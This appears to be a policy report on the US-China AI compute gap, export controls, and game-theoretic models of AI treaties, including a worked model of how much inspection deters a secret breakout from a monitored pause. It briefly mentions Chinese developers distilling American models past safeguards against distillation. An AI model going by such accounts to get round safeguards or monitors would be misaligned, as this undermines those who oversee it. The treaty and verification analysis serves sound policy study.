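The market reacted quickly. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At October's rental prices, that sum would rent about 2,200 Nvidia B300 chips for a year. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled. Supply was already tightening before the rule. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for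 China*, reported that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers and that a rack of B300s cost up to $2.8 million on the black market.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in July, in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, that the company's next model, Kimi K4, was to be much larger than K3 and need more Blackwell chips.

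A longer interval between releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as competitive as the last. Suppose every major Moonshot release arrives two months behind the American frontier. With six months between releases, the lag rises to eight months before the next one and averages five; with 12 months, it rises to 14 and averages eight. Minor updates and other Chinese developers' models would offset some of this increase. But Z.ai, which had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, is also late, and one of the sources said the new rule could push the launch into 2027.

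### Why a sevenfold gap costs only months

If compute were the only source of progress, China would be much further behind than it is. Developers have increased the compute used in frontier training runs about fivefold a year. At that rate, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would be training models with as much compute as the leader used 15 months ago.

However, better algorithms and data also improve models. If these reached both countries at the same time, the follower would be behind only in the share of progress that comes from compute. The table shows the lag for different assumptions about that share.

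| Share of progress due to compute | Lag with a seventh of the compute | Lag with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 15 months | 34 months |
| Half | 7 months | 17 months |
| A quarter | 4 months | 9 months |

The lower two figures in the middle column are close to the lags that public benchmarks and government tests have found. They are small because compute has diminishing returns. In this calculation, each fivefold increase in compute brings the same improvement, so a sevenfold advantage equals only slightly more than one year's growth.

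The calculation depends on how quickly American methods diffuse to China. If they took six months, the lag would be longer than the table shows. But many arrive sooner, and distillation gives Chinese developers some of the results of American compute directly. One anonymous source told The Business Times that GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because of better American safeguards against distillation. This is only one account, but it is what one would expect if diffusion had been making up for missing chips.

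Chinese efficiency gains are a weaker explanation. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. Stanford HAI reports that an American model, OLMo 3.1 Think, achieved results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But efficient methods help Chinese developers catch up only until American developers, who have seven times as many chips, adopt them too.

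American companies also spend much of their compute on serving customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute this way in 2025. If all American developers did the same and Chinese developers spent all their compute on research, the ratio of American to Chinese research compute would fall from about 7:1 to 3.6:1. Assuming compute accounts for half of progress, this would shorten China's lag from seven months to five. The real effect must be smaller, because Chinese companies also use some of their compute to serve customers.

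National totals may also understate the gap between leading US and Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, and China divides its smaller supply among more of them. At the end of 2025, xAI alone had about a third as much compute as all of China.

Diminishing returns and diffusion therefore seem to explain most of the small lag, and rented chips and American customers may each account for another month or two. A small lag is harder to explain when the compute gap is a hundredfold. Kimi K2 Thinking was roughly six months behind Grok 4, a shorter lag than even the most generous row of the table allows. xAI may have used its compute poorly, or Moonshot may have benefited a lot from other companies' models.

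### Will the compute gap grow?

Most forecasts to 2028 expect the US lead in computing power to last. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even smuggling ten times as much memory as Huawei could get at home would raise this only to about 11 per cent. In January 2026 several Chinese technology leaders also played down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

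The opposing forecast is that export controls will speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. Developers who can't buy Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and their complaints help Huawei fix its software. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. It says this could put China at the centre of world AI development.

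IFP, an American think tank that favours controls, replies that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. Equipment limits its output, so extra demand would not produce more chips. Beijing could also create demand for Huawei's chips by restricting imports of American ones, even if Washington allowed their sale. This is a good argument about chip output over the next few years. It is less convincing about software, which improves with use, and it doesn't settle what happens once Chinese factories have more equipment of their own.

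Both sides can cite Epoch's figures. Huawei's output falls as a share of Nvidia's between 2026 and 2028 because the foreign memory runs out. But if only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM are counted, the gap shrinks from nearly 200-fold to about 100-fold. Chinese memory production grows quickly over those two years, while the lead of Nvidia's chips over Huawei's widens.

After 2030 the forecasts diverge much more. In Epoch's optimistic case for China, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of world compute, measured in power, will rise to around 15 per cent by 2031. The forecaster who replied to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* sees "a very serious chance" that China will overtake the United States in both compute and AI after 2030, if it masters the most advanced lithography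 while American developers run short of electricity.

The American lead also depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A war or blockade could stop that supply. But Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor supply shock as the American economy, so a crisis would not clearly help it catch up.

### Electricity, engineers and factories

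China's advantage in electricity matters only if it has chips to use the power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the state aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 billion billion operations per second in 2025 under a programme called "East Data, West Compute". Plentiful power makes it easier to run inefficient chips in large numbers. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 2.1 kilowatts each, yet its computing capacity is 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. For now, chips limit China's computing capacity more than electricity does, and they constrain the American build-out too. Electricity could become a real advantage for China around 2030 if Chinese factories were making many more chips by then.

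Engineers affect frontier models more directly. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, cites a count in The Economist that puts China and the United States well ahead of other countries in the number of top AI researchers working there. Skilled researchers can develop methods themselves and adopt other people's quickly, which helps explain why diffusion works so well. They are less able to make up for a shortage of chips when progress depends on experiments, because each experiment needs compute.

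Industrial deployment has the weakest connection to frontier AI capabilities. A country that puts good AI into its factories, ports and armed forces may gain more wealth and power than one that has a slightly better model but uses it less. China's open-weight models suit wide deployment because manufacturers can run them without paying the developer. But this means deployment brings developers little money for the next training run, so it does little to close a six-month gap with the frontier.

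### The next two years

Evidence about chipmaking inputs, such as memory, is most useful for setting an upper limit on how many chips China can make. Huawei's chips for 2027 depend on memory factories that already exist or are under construction, and Epoch assumes it takes about five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished chip. Epoch projects that computing capacity at Horinger will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Chinese chip production is therefore very unlikely to jump suddenly to Nvidia's level before the end of 2028.

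Policy could change China's supply of compute much faster than its factories can. Licences for three million H200s would more than double the compute China had at the end of 2025, while strict enforcement of the November rule could remove most of its rented capacity within months. Factory counts are no basis for predicting which of these Washington will choose, or whether Beijing would let its companies buy the chips.

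It is also hard to predict how much a larger compute gap would widen the capability gap. If compute accounts for half of progress, doubling the American compute advantage from 7:1 to 14:1 would add two to three months to China's lag. If compute accounts for a quarter, doubling the advantage would add about one month, which is less than the difference between some benchmark estimates of the lag. A new training method could have a larger effect than either, as could AI that speeds up research, which would let American developers get more from each chip if they had it first.

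## How bargaining theory treats a lead that may not last

Forecasts disagree about whether the American lead in AI will last. Negotiators have to consider how the gap may change as well as its current size, because a treaty signed in 2027 would still have to suit both governments in 2032. Political scientists have mostly studied this problem in connection with war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that fighting is destructive. Two states could divide a prize according to their chances of winning it and keep what the fight would have destroyed, so some bargain should leave both better off than fighting.

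Fearon finds two main reasons why states still fail to agree. Each state has private information about its own strength and resolve, and can get better terms by exaggerating or hiding them. States may also face a commitment problem, because one that grows stronger could later break the bargain.

For AI, the damaging alternative to a bargain is a *contest*, which could be an all-out race, an embargo on chips or preventive sabotage instead of a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect such sabotage when any state seeks AI dominance.

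### A secure lead

A lead is secure if the follower is unlikely to close it. A secure leader can stop for safety tests or wait for inspectors without falling behind, and it can offer chips or technical help in return for limits. But it also has the most to give up. If it would win a contest 95 per cent of the time, and the contest would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, then contesting is worth 76 per cent of the prize to the leader and 4 per cent to the follower. Both sides would prefer many possible bargains to a contest, but all of those bargains give the leader at least 76 per cent.

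The follower might sign a treaty because it would probably lose a contest and could get something for staying out of one. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of coming first are high, the pact works only if the gap is neither very large nor very small, so a secure lead can rule it out.

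The follower's main reason to refuse a treaty is that it may be unable to hold the leader to its promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, gives a country that builds superintelligence alone a better than even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. If it did, nobody could punish it for breaking earlier agreements. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse such an advantage. It concludes that rivals would be hard to convince if they were sure the advantage was coming, and easier to convince if they were unsure.

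### A shrinking lead

A leader whose lead is shrinking has a reason to sign a treaty soon, because the terms it can get will worsen. The follower has a reason to wait for better terms. But waiting is risky, because the leader may choose conflict over a treaty while it is still ahead. The follower might therefore want to offer the leader enough concessions to prevent this, if it can.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of two periods. A contest in the first period would decide who gets the prize in both periods, but would destroy 20 per cent of its value. The leader would win the contest 80 per cent of the time, so the expected value of contesting now is 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 for the leader and 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.32 for the follower.

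To prevent the contest, the follower can give up the whole first period, worth 1. Whatever it promises for the second period, once it is stronger it will give the leader only what the leader could still win by contesting then. If the leader's chance of winning has fallen to 50 per cent by then, that is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the whole offer is worth 1.40 and the leader accepts. If the chance has fallen to 30 per cent, the offer is worth only 1.24, and the leader contests now.

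The deal fails even though both sides could have done better, since they would share 2 under an agreement and only 1.60 after a contest. The follower would promise 0.30 for the second period, but the leader knows that the follower will give only 0.24 when the time comes. As Fearon points out, a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack.

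In this example the deal fails if the leader's later chance is below 35 per cent, assuming, as Fearon does, that the rising side sets the later terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most a rising side could credibly promise, which is everything except what it could win in a later contest. The follower could offer that much if the leader set the later terms.

| Leader's later chance of winning | Best offer if the follower sets later terms | Best offer if the leader sets later terms |
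|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| 30 per cent | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| 5 per cent | 1.04 | 1.24 |

With the more generous offers, the deal fails only if the leader's later chance is below 10 per cent. Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the bargain would save. Here the bargain saves 0.40. If the leader's later chance is 5 per cent, the value to the follower of contesting rises by 0.44, from 0.32 now to 0.76 later. Because this is more than 0.40, no promise is enough.

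The speed of the shift therefore matters more than its direction. If China caught up gradually over a decade, the two governments could revise their terms as the gap narrowed. A new training method or a change in export policy could shift power too quickly for them to adjust.

A treaty can also slow the shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own future strength, since this removes the other side's reason to attack. China could do this by accepting a ceiling on chips that inspectors could verify. If the ceiling kept the leader's later chance at 50 per cent instead of 30, the deal in the example would hold. Such a deal depends heavily on how fast the follower advances during a pause, and Gan has solved a model of this.

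### Parity

At parity, neither side expects to win. If a contest destroys 20 per cent of the prize and each side has an even chance of winning, contesting is worth 40 per cent of the prize to each, and any split between 40–60 and 60–40 is better for both than contesting. Equal limits would also be easier to defend at home than limits that favour a rival. Either side might still refuse a deal because a small breakout might decide the outcome. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

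In Powell's version of this problem, if conflict would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, no division can deter both sides once breaking out first raises each side's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points. For example, a side that holds half the prize and would otherwise have an even chance of winning could break out, win more than 62.5 per cent of the time and expect more than half the prize (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

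How much a breakout adds depends on the existing gap. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the chance of winning as

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where *decisiveness*, m, measures how far a small lead in performance settles the race. When m is zero, the race is a coin toss. When m is very large, the better performer always wins.

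Suppose m is 6 and a secret breakout adds 0.1 to either side's performance. At parity, a breakout raises that side's chance of winning from 50 to 65 per cent, which is enough to undermine any division. If one side leads by 0.5, a breakout by the leader raises its chance only from 95 to 97 per cent, and a breakout by the follower raises its chance from 5 to 8 per cent. Neither gain is large enough to prevent a deal.

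Faster detection would help at parity. If inspectors caught the breakout when it had added only 0.05, the cheat's chance of winning would be 57 per cent, and a deal would again be possible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies a similar test to treaty design, favouring the agreement under which defecting first least increases a side's chance of winning.

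### Is it safer to know the size of the gap?

If private information prevents bargains, agreed measurements of the gap should help. Suppose a contest would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, and each side believes it would win 70 per cent of the time. Each then expects 56 per cent of the prize from a contest, and no division can give both that much. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider such disagreement likely because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it.

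*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a race without an agreement. In its model, each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance that this AI works equals the team's safety level, and if the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone.

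A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is *enmity*. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.25, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To win, the follower would have to cut its own level below 0.25, which would give it less than a 25 per cent chance of success. It does not try, because losing is worth 0.25 to it (the leader's 0.5 chance of success times the 0.5 that the follower gains if the leader succeeds). If the lead shrinks to 0.125, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.25, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent, and at parity it takes no precautions.

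In this model, disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ (which sets how much capability matters) at 2, the chance of disaster is zero in that case, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both. Sharing this information can reduce the risk when the teams are less hostile and capability matters less. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the chance is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if each knows both.

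Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption and find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that the higher score is very likely to win. In the example they plot, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at m = 6, where m measures decisiveness. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but they cut corners if they learn that they are close. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains little, so the reduction in competition has the stronger effect. They also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, as are races in which the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster.

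Whether a wide gap makes a race safer can depend on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a follower facing a moderately hostile rival will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that related work by Stafford and others found that a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

These results do not contradict Fearon's, because the racers in these models cannot make agreements. They can use information about a rival only to adjust their own precautions. Publishing exact measurements of a narrow gap could therefore be harmful when no treaty is in prospect, but useful to governments that are already negotiating one.

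### Why inspection can be a threat

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating does not fully explain the rarity of arms control, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. In their model, one state may arm and another may respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. If inspection revealed only whether the first state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Perfect inspectors would report a violation at once, and the other state could respond just as it would have without a treaty.

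In practice, inspectors may also discover a base's weaknesses, recruit spies or collect targets for an attack. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. For some weapons, no level of inspection does both, so states can limit only what they can monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in three settings that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

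The trade-off depends on what inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman contrast the few large, slow plants that make nuclear material with the small workshops that could turn it into bombs. Counting chips in large data centres resembles checking the plants. Finding out the purpose of a training run is more like searching the workshops, because inspectors may have to read code and test results, and civilian and military training can look much the same.

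Each government would have its own reasons to refuse inspections. Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory could take home the methods that keep the laboratory ahead. Anthropic redacted METR's report for a similar reason. American inspectors in China might find smuggled chips or military users. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to harm a closed state more, because less about it is already public.

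The size of the lead also changes the trade-off, because a leader far ahead has less need for fast detection but more valuable secrets to lose.

### If a contest could destroy both sides

The bargaining examples so far leave out the danger that motivates most proposals for an AI treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of catastrophe from racing to superintelligence at 15 per cent, based on surveys of researchers. Suppose any contest in the two-period example carries that risk, and a catastrophe leaves both sides with nothing.

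With a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, contesting now is worth 0.85 × 1.28 = 1.09 to the leader. If its later chance is 30 per cent, the follower's offer is worth 1 + 0.85 × 0.24 = 1.20, so the deal that failed without the risk now holds. A 4 per cent risk would have been enough. At 15 per cent, the leader's later chance can fall to 13 per cent before the deal fails, compared with 35 per cent without the risk. If the leader also thinks a catastrophe would be worse than defeat, and counts it as a loss of 1, contesting is worth only 0.94, so it would accept control of the first period alone, which is worth 1.

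Shared danger also makes parity more stable. If a breakout starts a race with a 15 per cent risk of disaster for both sides, it has to raise the cheat's chance of winning by more than 23 percentage points before it undermines every possible division. Without that risk, the threshold is 12.5 points.

However, shared danger does not guarantee restraint. Armstrong and colleagues already assume that a disaster hits everyone, and their rivals still take no precautions at parity. With enmity at 1, a rival's success is no better than a disaster, so neither side has much reason to be careful. Roussel and colleagues let catastrophe be worse than defeat and find four possible outcomes:

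- Both sides pause, because each fears catastrophe too much to race.
- Both would rather pause than race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.
- The leader pauses, and the follower races to overtake it.
- Both race, which is the usual outcome near parity if they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that whether states build superintelligence depends on trust, because each would refrain if it believed the other would. If that is right, a treaty should be fairly easy to reach, since Fearon doubts that two states would struggle to coordinate if coordination were their only problem. But neither government can observe how much danger the other sees, and a state that secretly expected to win safely would make the same promises as a frightened one.

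Coe and Vaynman's argument holds up better than the others when AI endangers both countries. The shared danger makes an agreement more valuable, so weaker inspection may be enough to deter cheating. But inspection would still be risky, because inspectors would know where the data centres are, and a government that expects a rival's AI project to end in catastrophe has more reason to sabotage it.

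### If only one side believes in the danger or the prize

In the two-period example, fear of catastrophe can make a deal possible only if the leader feels it. A leader that sees no danger still expects 1.28 from contesting and 1.24 from a deal, so it contests, however frightened the follower is. If only the leader is frightened, the deal holds, but the leader will settle for 1.09 instead of 1.28. Either side can therefore get better terms by appearing unafraid. Each side's fear is private information of the kind Fearon describes, except that it concerns a belief about technology instead of military strength. Governments thus have a reason to play down risks in public even if they privately take them seriously.

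Beliefs about what the winner would gain matter just as much. The examples assume that the winner takes everything, but superior AI might bring a much smaller advantage. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly.

Suppose both governments think the winner would get 60 per cent and the loser 40. Contesting is then worth only 0.90 to the leader, so the first period's benefits alone would be enough to persuade it not to contest. A small prize also weakens the case for a treaty. If neither government expected a decisive advantage or a catastrophe, a ban on advanced training would deprive both of useful products and protect them from little. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify reluctance to restrict civilian uses as a general difficulty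 in controlling technology that also has military uses.

A deal is hardest to reach when the two sides disagree. Suppose the leader believes that the winner takes everything, while the follower expects a 60–40 split. The leader wants at least 1.28. The follower, which expects defeat to be less bad, wants at least 0.70. Together they demand 1.98 out of a possible 2, which leaves only 0.02 to bargain over. If the leader put its chance of winning now at 82 per cent while the follower still put it at 80, no division would satisfy both.

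This case is plausible. Rendall and colleagues describe widespread American talk of a race whose winner could dominate, but they judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Beijing might then see little reason to make concessions in return for an American pause. If Beijing does not yet believe that the winner could dominate, Washington could also convince it by racing.

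## A worked model of a pause between a leader and a follower

The follower can become better able to cheat even while a treaty pauses AI development. Gan works out how much time a country would have to respond to a rival's secret advance, how that time changes during a pause, and what deterring such a breakout would require. In the paper's main example, a leader and a follower can sustain a monitored pause only until month 18.9. After that, the burden of deterring a breakout exceeds the pause's value to them. Gan uses the model to test Plan A, whose pause would last five years.

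Gan's inputs are illustrative. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are based on judgments in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months and the catch-up time at about a year. Gan has no evidence for how much each government values winning, so those numbers are assumptions.

### How a six-month lag becomes a 12-month catch-up

Suppose the follower's own research adds *a* points a month, and diffusion closes a share *d* of the gap, *G*, each month. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks by *a* + *dG* points a month, and it reaches zero after

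ln(1 + dG/a) / d months.

Developers A and B, from the example at the start, were 8 points and six months apart. If B's own research adds 0.27 points a month and diffusion closes 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month, diffusion adds 1.04 points in the first month. Together they give B its speed of 1.3 points a month at first, and the formula gives a catch-up time of about 12 months.

The ratio of catch-up time to lag depends only on *u*, which is diffusion divided by own research (*dG/a*) at the moment the leader stops:

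catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If diffusion supplies half of the follower's speed, *u* is 1 and the ratio is 1.4. If it supplies four fifths, as it does for B, the ratio is 2. The share needed for a given catch-up time varies widely across the AI Futures Project's range for the lead. For a one-year catch-up time, diffusion would have to supply 94 per cent of the follower's speed if the lead is four months, but only 58 per cent if it is eight months.

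In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as AI models improve and chips accumulate. This version reproduces the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time only if diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured either number for China.

A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. It keeps some lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the full model, matching that pace takes under 1 per cent of the leader's compute, compared with half at full speed. But the gap still shrinks, so the leader has less and less time to react if it later decides to stop.

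The leader can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower. Halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Gan treats better security for algorithms as a way to slow diffusion and hardware restrictions as a way to slow the follower's research. Neither calculation includes the cost of these policies or the possibility that the follower responds by investing more.

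### The payoffs and the price of inspection

Gan then models the two countries as players in a game. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country pays for the inspections and then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance.

Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half the control, so surviving is worth 3. A catastrophe reduces the value to 0.

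| What happens to a country | Risk of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

For example, a mutual pause yields 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both countries race and get 1.0 each.

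Let *m* be the average number of times a month that inspectors would find a hidden programme, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that they find it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts, because racing pays 1.0 and waiting pays only 0.6, and the cheat also ends up with 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating therefore does not pay if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

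This simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The least monitoring that deters cheating is 0.383/w findings a month, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, but each unit of *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The minimum needed to deter cheating, 0.383/w, equals this maximum when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause adds.

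At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, and a rate of 0.0319 findings a month is enough to deter cheating. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a hidden programme and would have only a 32 per cent chance of finding it within the window. This is enough because a country that is caught loses most of what the pause was worth to it, but a government that tried a breakout anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of success.

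Real governments would probably want better odds. A 90 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. The highest rate they would pay for gives them a 49 per cent chance. A treaty that satisfies Gan's condition could therefore look quite unsafe to the legislators who had to ratify it.

Even when inspections meet both limits, the two countries may still race, because each does better by advancing if it expects the other to advance. Gan's result therefore shows only that a pause can hold.

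### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither country improves its models, so the visible gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 does its own research twice as fast as it would have in month 0. Diffusion does not speed up in the same way, so the catch-up time falls by less than half, from 12 months to 8.61.

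| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, inspections could still deter a breakout, but they would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it could get from a race, so both would refuse them.

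An inspection standard that is adequate at the start of a pause can therefore become inadequate later. Inspectors who reliably find a hidden programme within ten months would be fast enough if it began in month 0, but if it began in month 12, they might not find it until more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader.

How long the pause is supportable depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every three months, the pause would be supportable only to month 10.9. Stanford estimates that world AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles about every seven months, slightly slower than Gan assumes.

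Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* independently makes a more alarming version of the same argument. Under Plan A, companies could still research new algorithms, as long as they published them, and an international body would ban the dangerous ones. A cheater could use all the banned methods at once, along with the chips that had accumulated. Forethought thinks a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. With a response window of one week, deterrence would cost about 30 times what either country gains from Gan's pause. Gan's model doesn't include a stock of banned methods, so it probably overstates the response window if research continues during a pause.

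### Ways to make a pause last longer

Cheaper inspection has the largest effect of any change Gan tries. At half the cost, the countries can afford to deter a breakout even when the window is only 3.45 months, and the pause is supportable until month 31.8. Gan's pause is due to end in month 36, so a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 would not catch up before the leader restarted. At double the cost, deterrence needs a window of 13.79 months, which is longer than the countries have even on the first day.

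The last supportable date also depends on how quickly a country can respond to a breakout. Gan's main example assumes that the country can restart its programme as soon as it learns of one. If restarting takes one month, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it takes two, it moves to month 10.9. Keeping idle research teams and training plans ready would therefore help a pause last, although the other side might see this as preparation for a breakout.

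The treaty could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month pause from 2.3 per cent to 1.6, a cut of about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking the treaty then becomes less tempting and inspections become worth more, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and the pause is supportable to month 25.5. The extension holds if checking the safety research adds no more than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring. Small changes in the value of cooperating can therefore change how long the pause is supportable, but the size of the risk cut is a guess because it comes from a simulation with different assumptions.

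A treaty could also control the window directly. *AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, proposes choosing limits so that a capable, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. Such estimates are unreliable, so the target is set long enough to leave at least one year if the estimate is wrong. If compute or algorithms improved, the limits would tighten, and the parties might have to destroy the parameters of their strongest models. In Gan's model, halting compute growth would be enough to stop the window from shrinking.

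### Rivals that are more alike

In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. Gan then keeps the six-month lag but replaces diffusion with faster research by the follower.

| Follower's progress from diffusion | Own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last supportable month |
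|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 | Never |
| None | 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 | Never |

The monitoring needed is inversely proportional to the window, so deterring a follower with the leader's compute takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the one in the main example. At the baseline cost, no pause between the leader and this follower can begin. At half that cost, a pause can begin because the necessary 3.45 months is less than 4.4, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

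It isn't clear which row describes China. China has roughly a seventh as much compute as the US. If its developers used it as productively as American ones, their own research would run at about 38 per cent of the American speed. That falls between the second and third rows, with a catch-up time of around eight months and a pause of about four. However, one leading Chinese model seems to have used less than a hundredth of the training compute of an American rival, which is closer to Gan's main example.

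The measured lag also matters. If diffusion accounts for four fifths of China's speed, a lag of three to six months gives a catch-up time of six to 12 months under the simple formula. Six months is too short for a pause at Gan's baseline cost.

If the two countries have equally capable models, a cheat takes the lead at once, and a window that ends when one side overtakes the other has no length at all. Gan therefore asks how large a lead the cheat needs before it becomes decisive. Suppose it needs the progress that a full-speed programme would make in the first Δ months after the countries stopped. After *t* months of the pause, the extra chips have reduced the time this takes to

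12 × log₂(1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) / 2^(t/12)) months.

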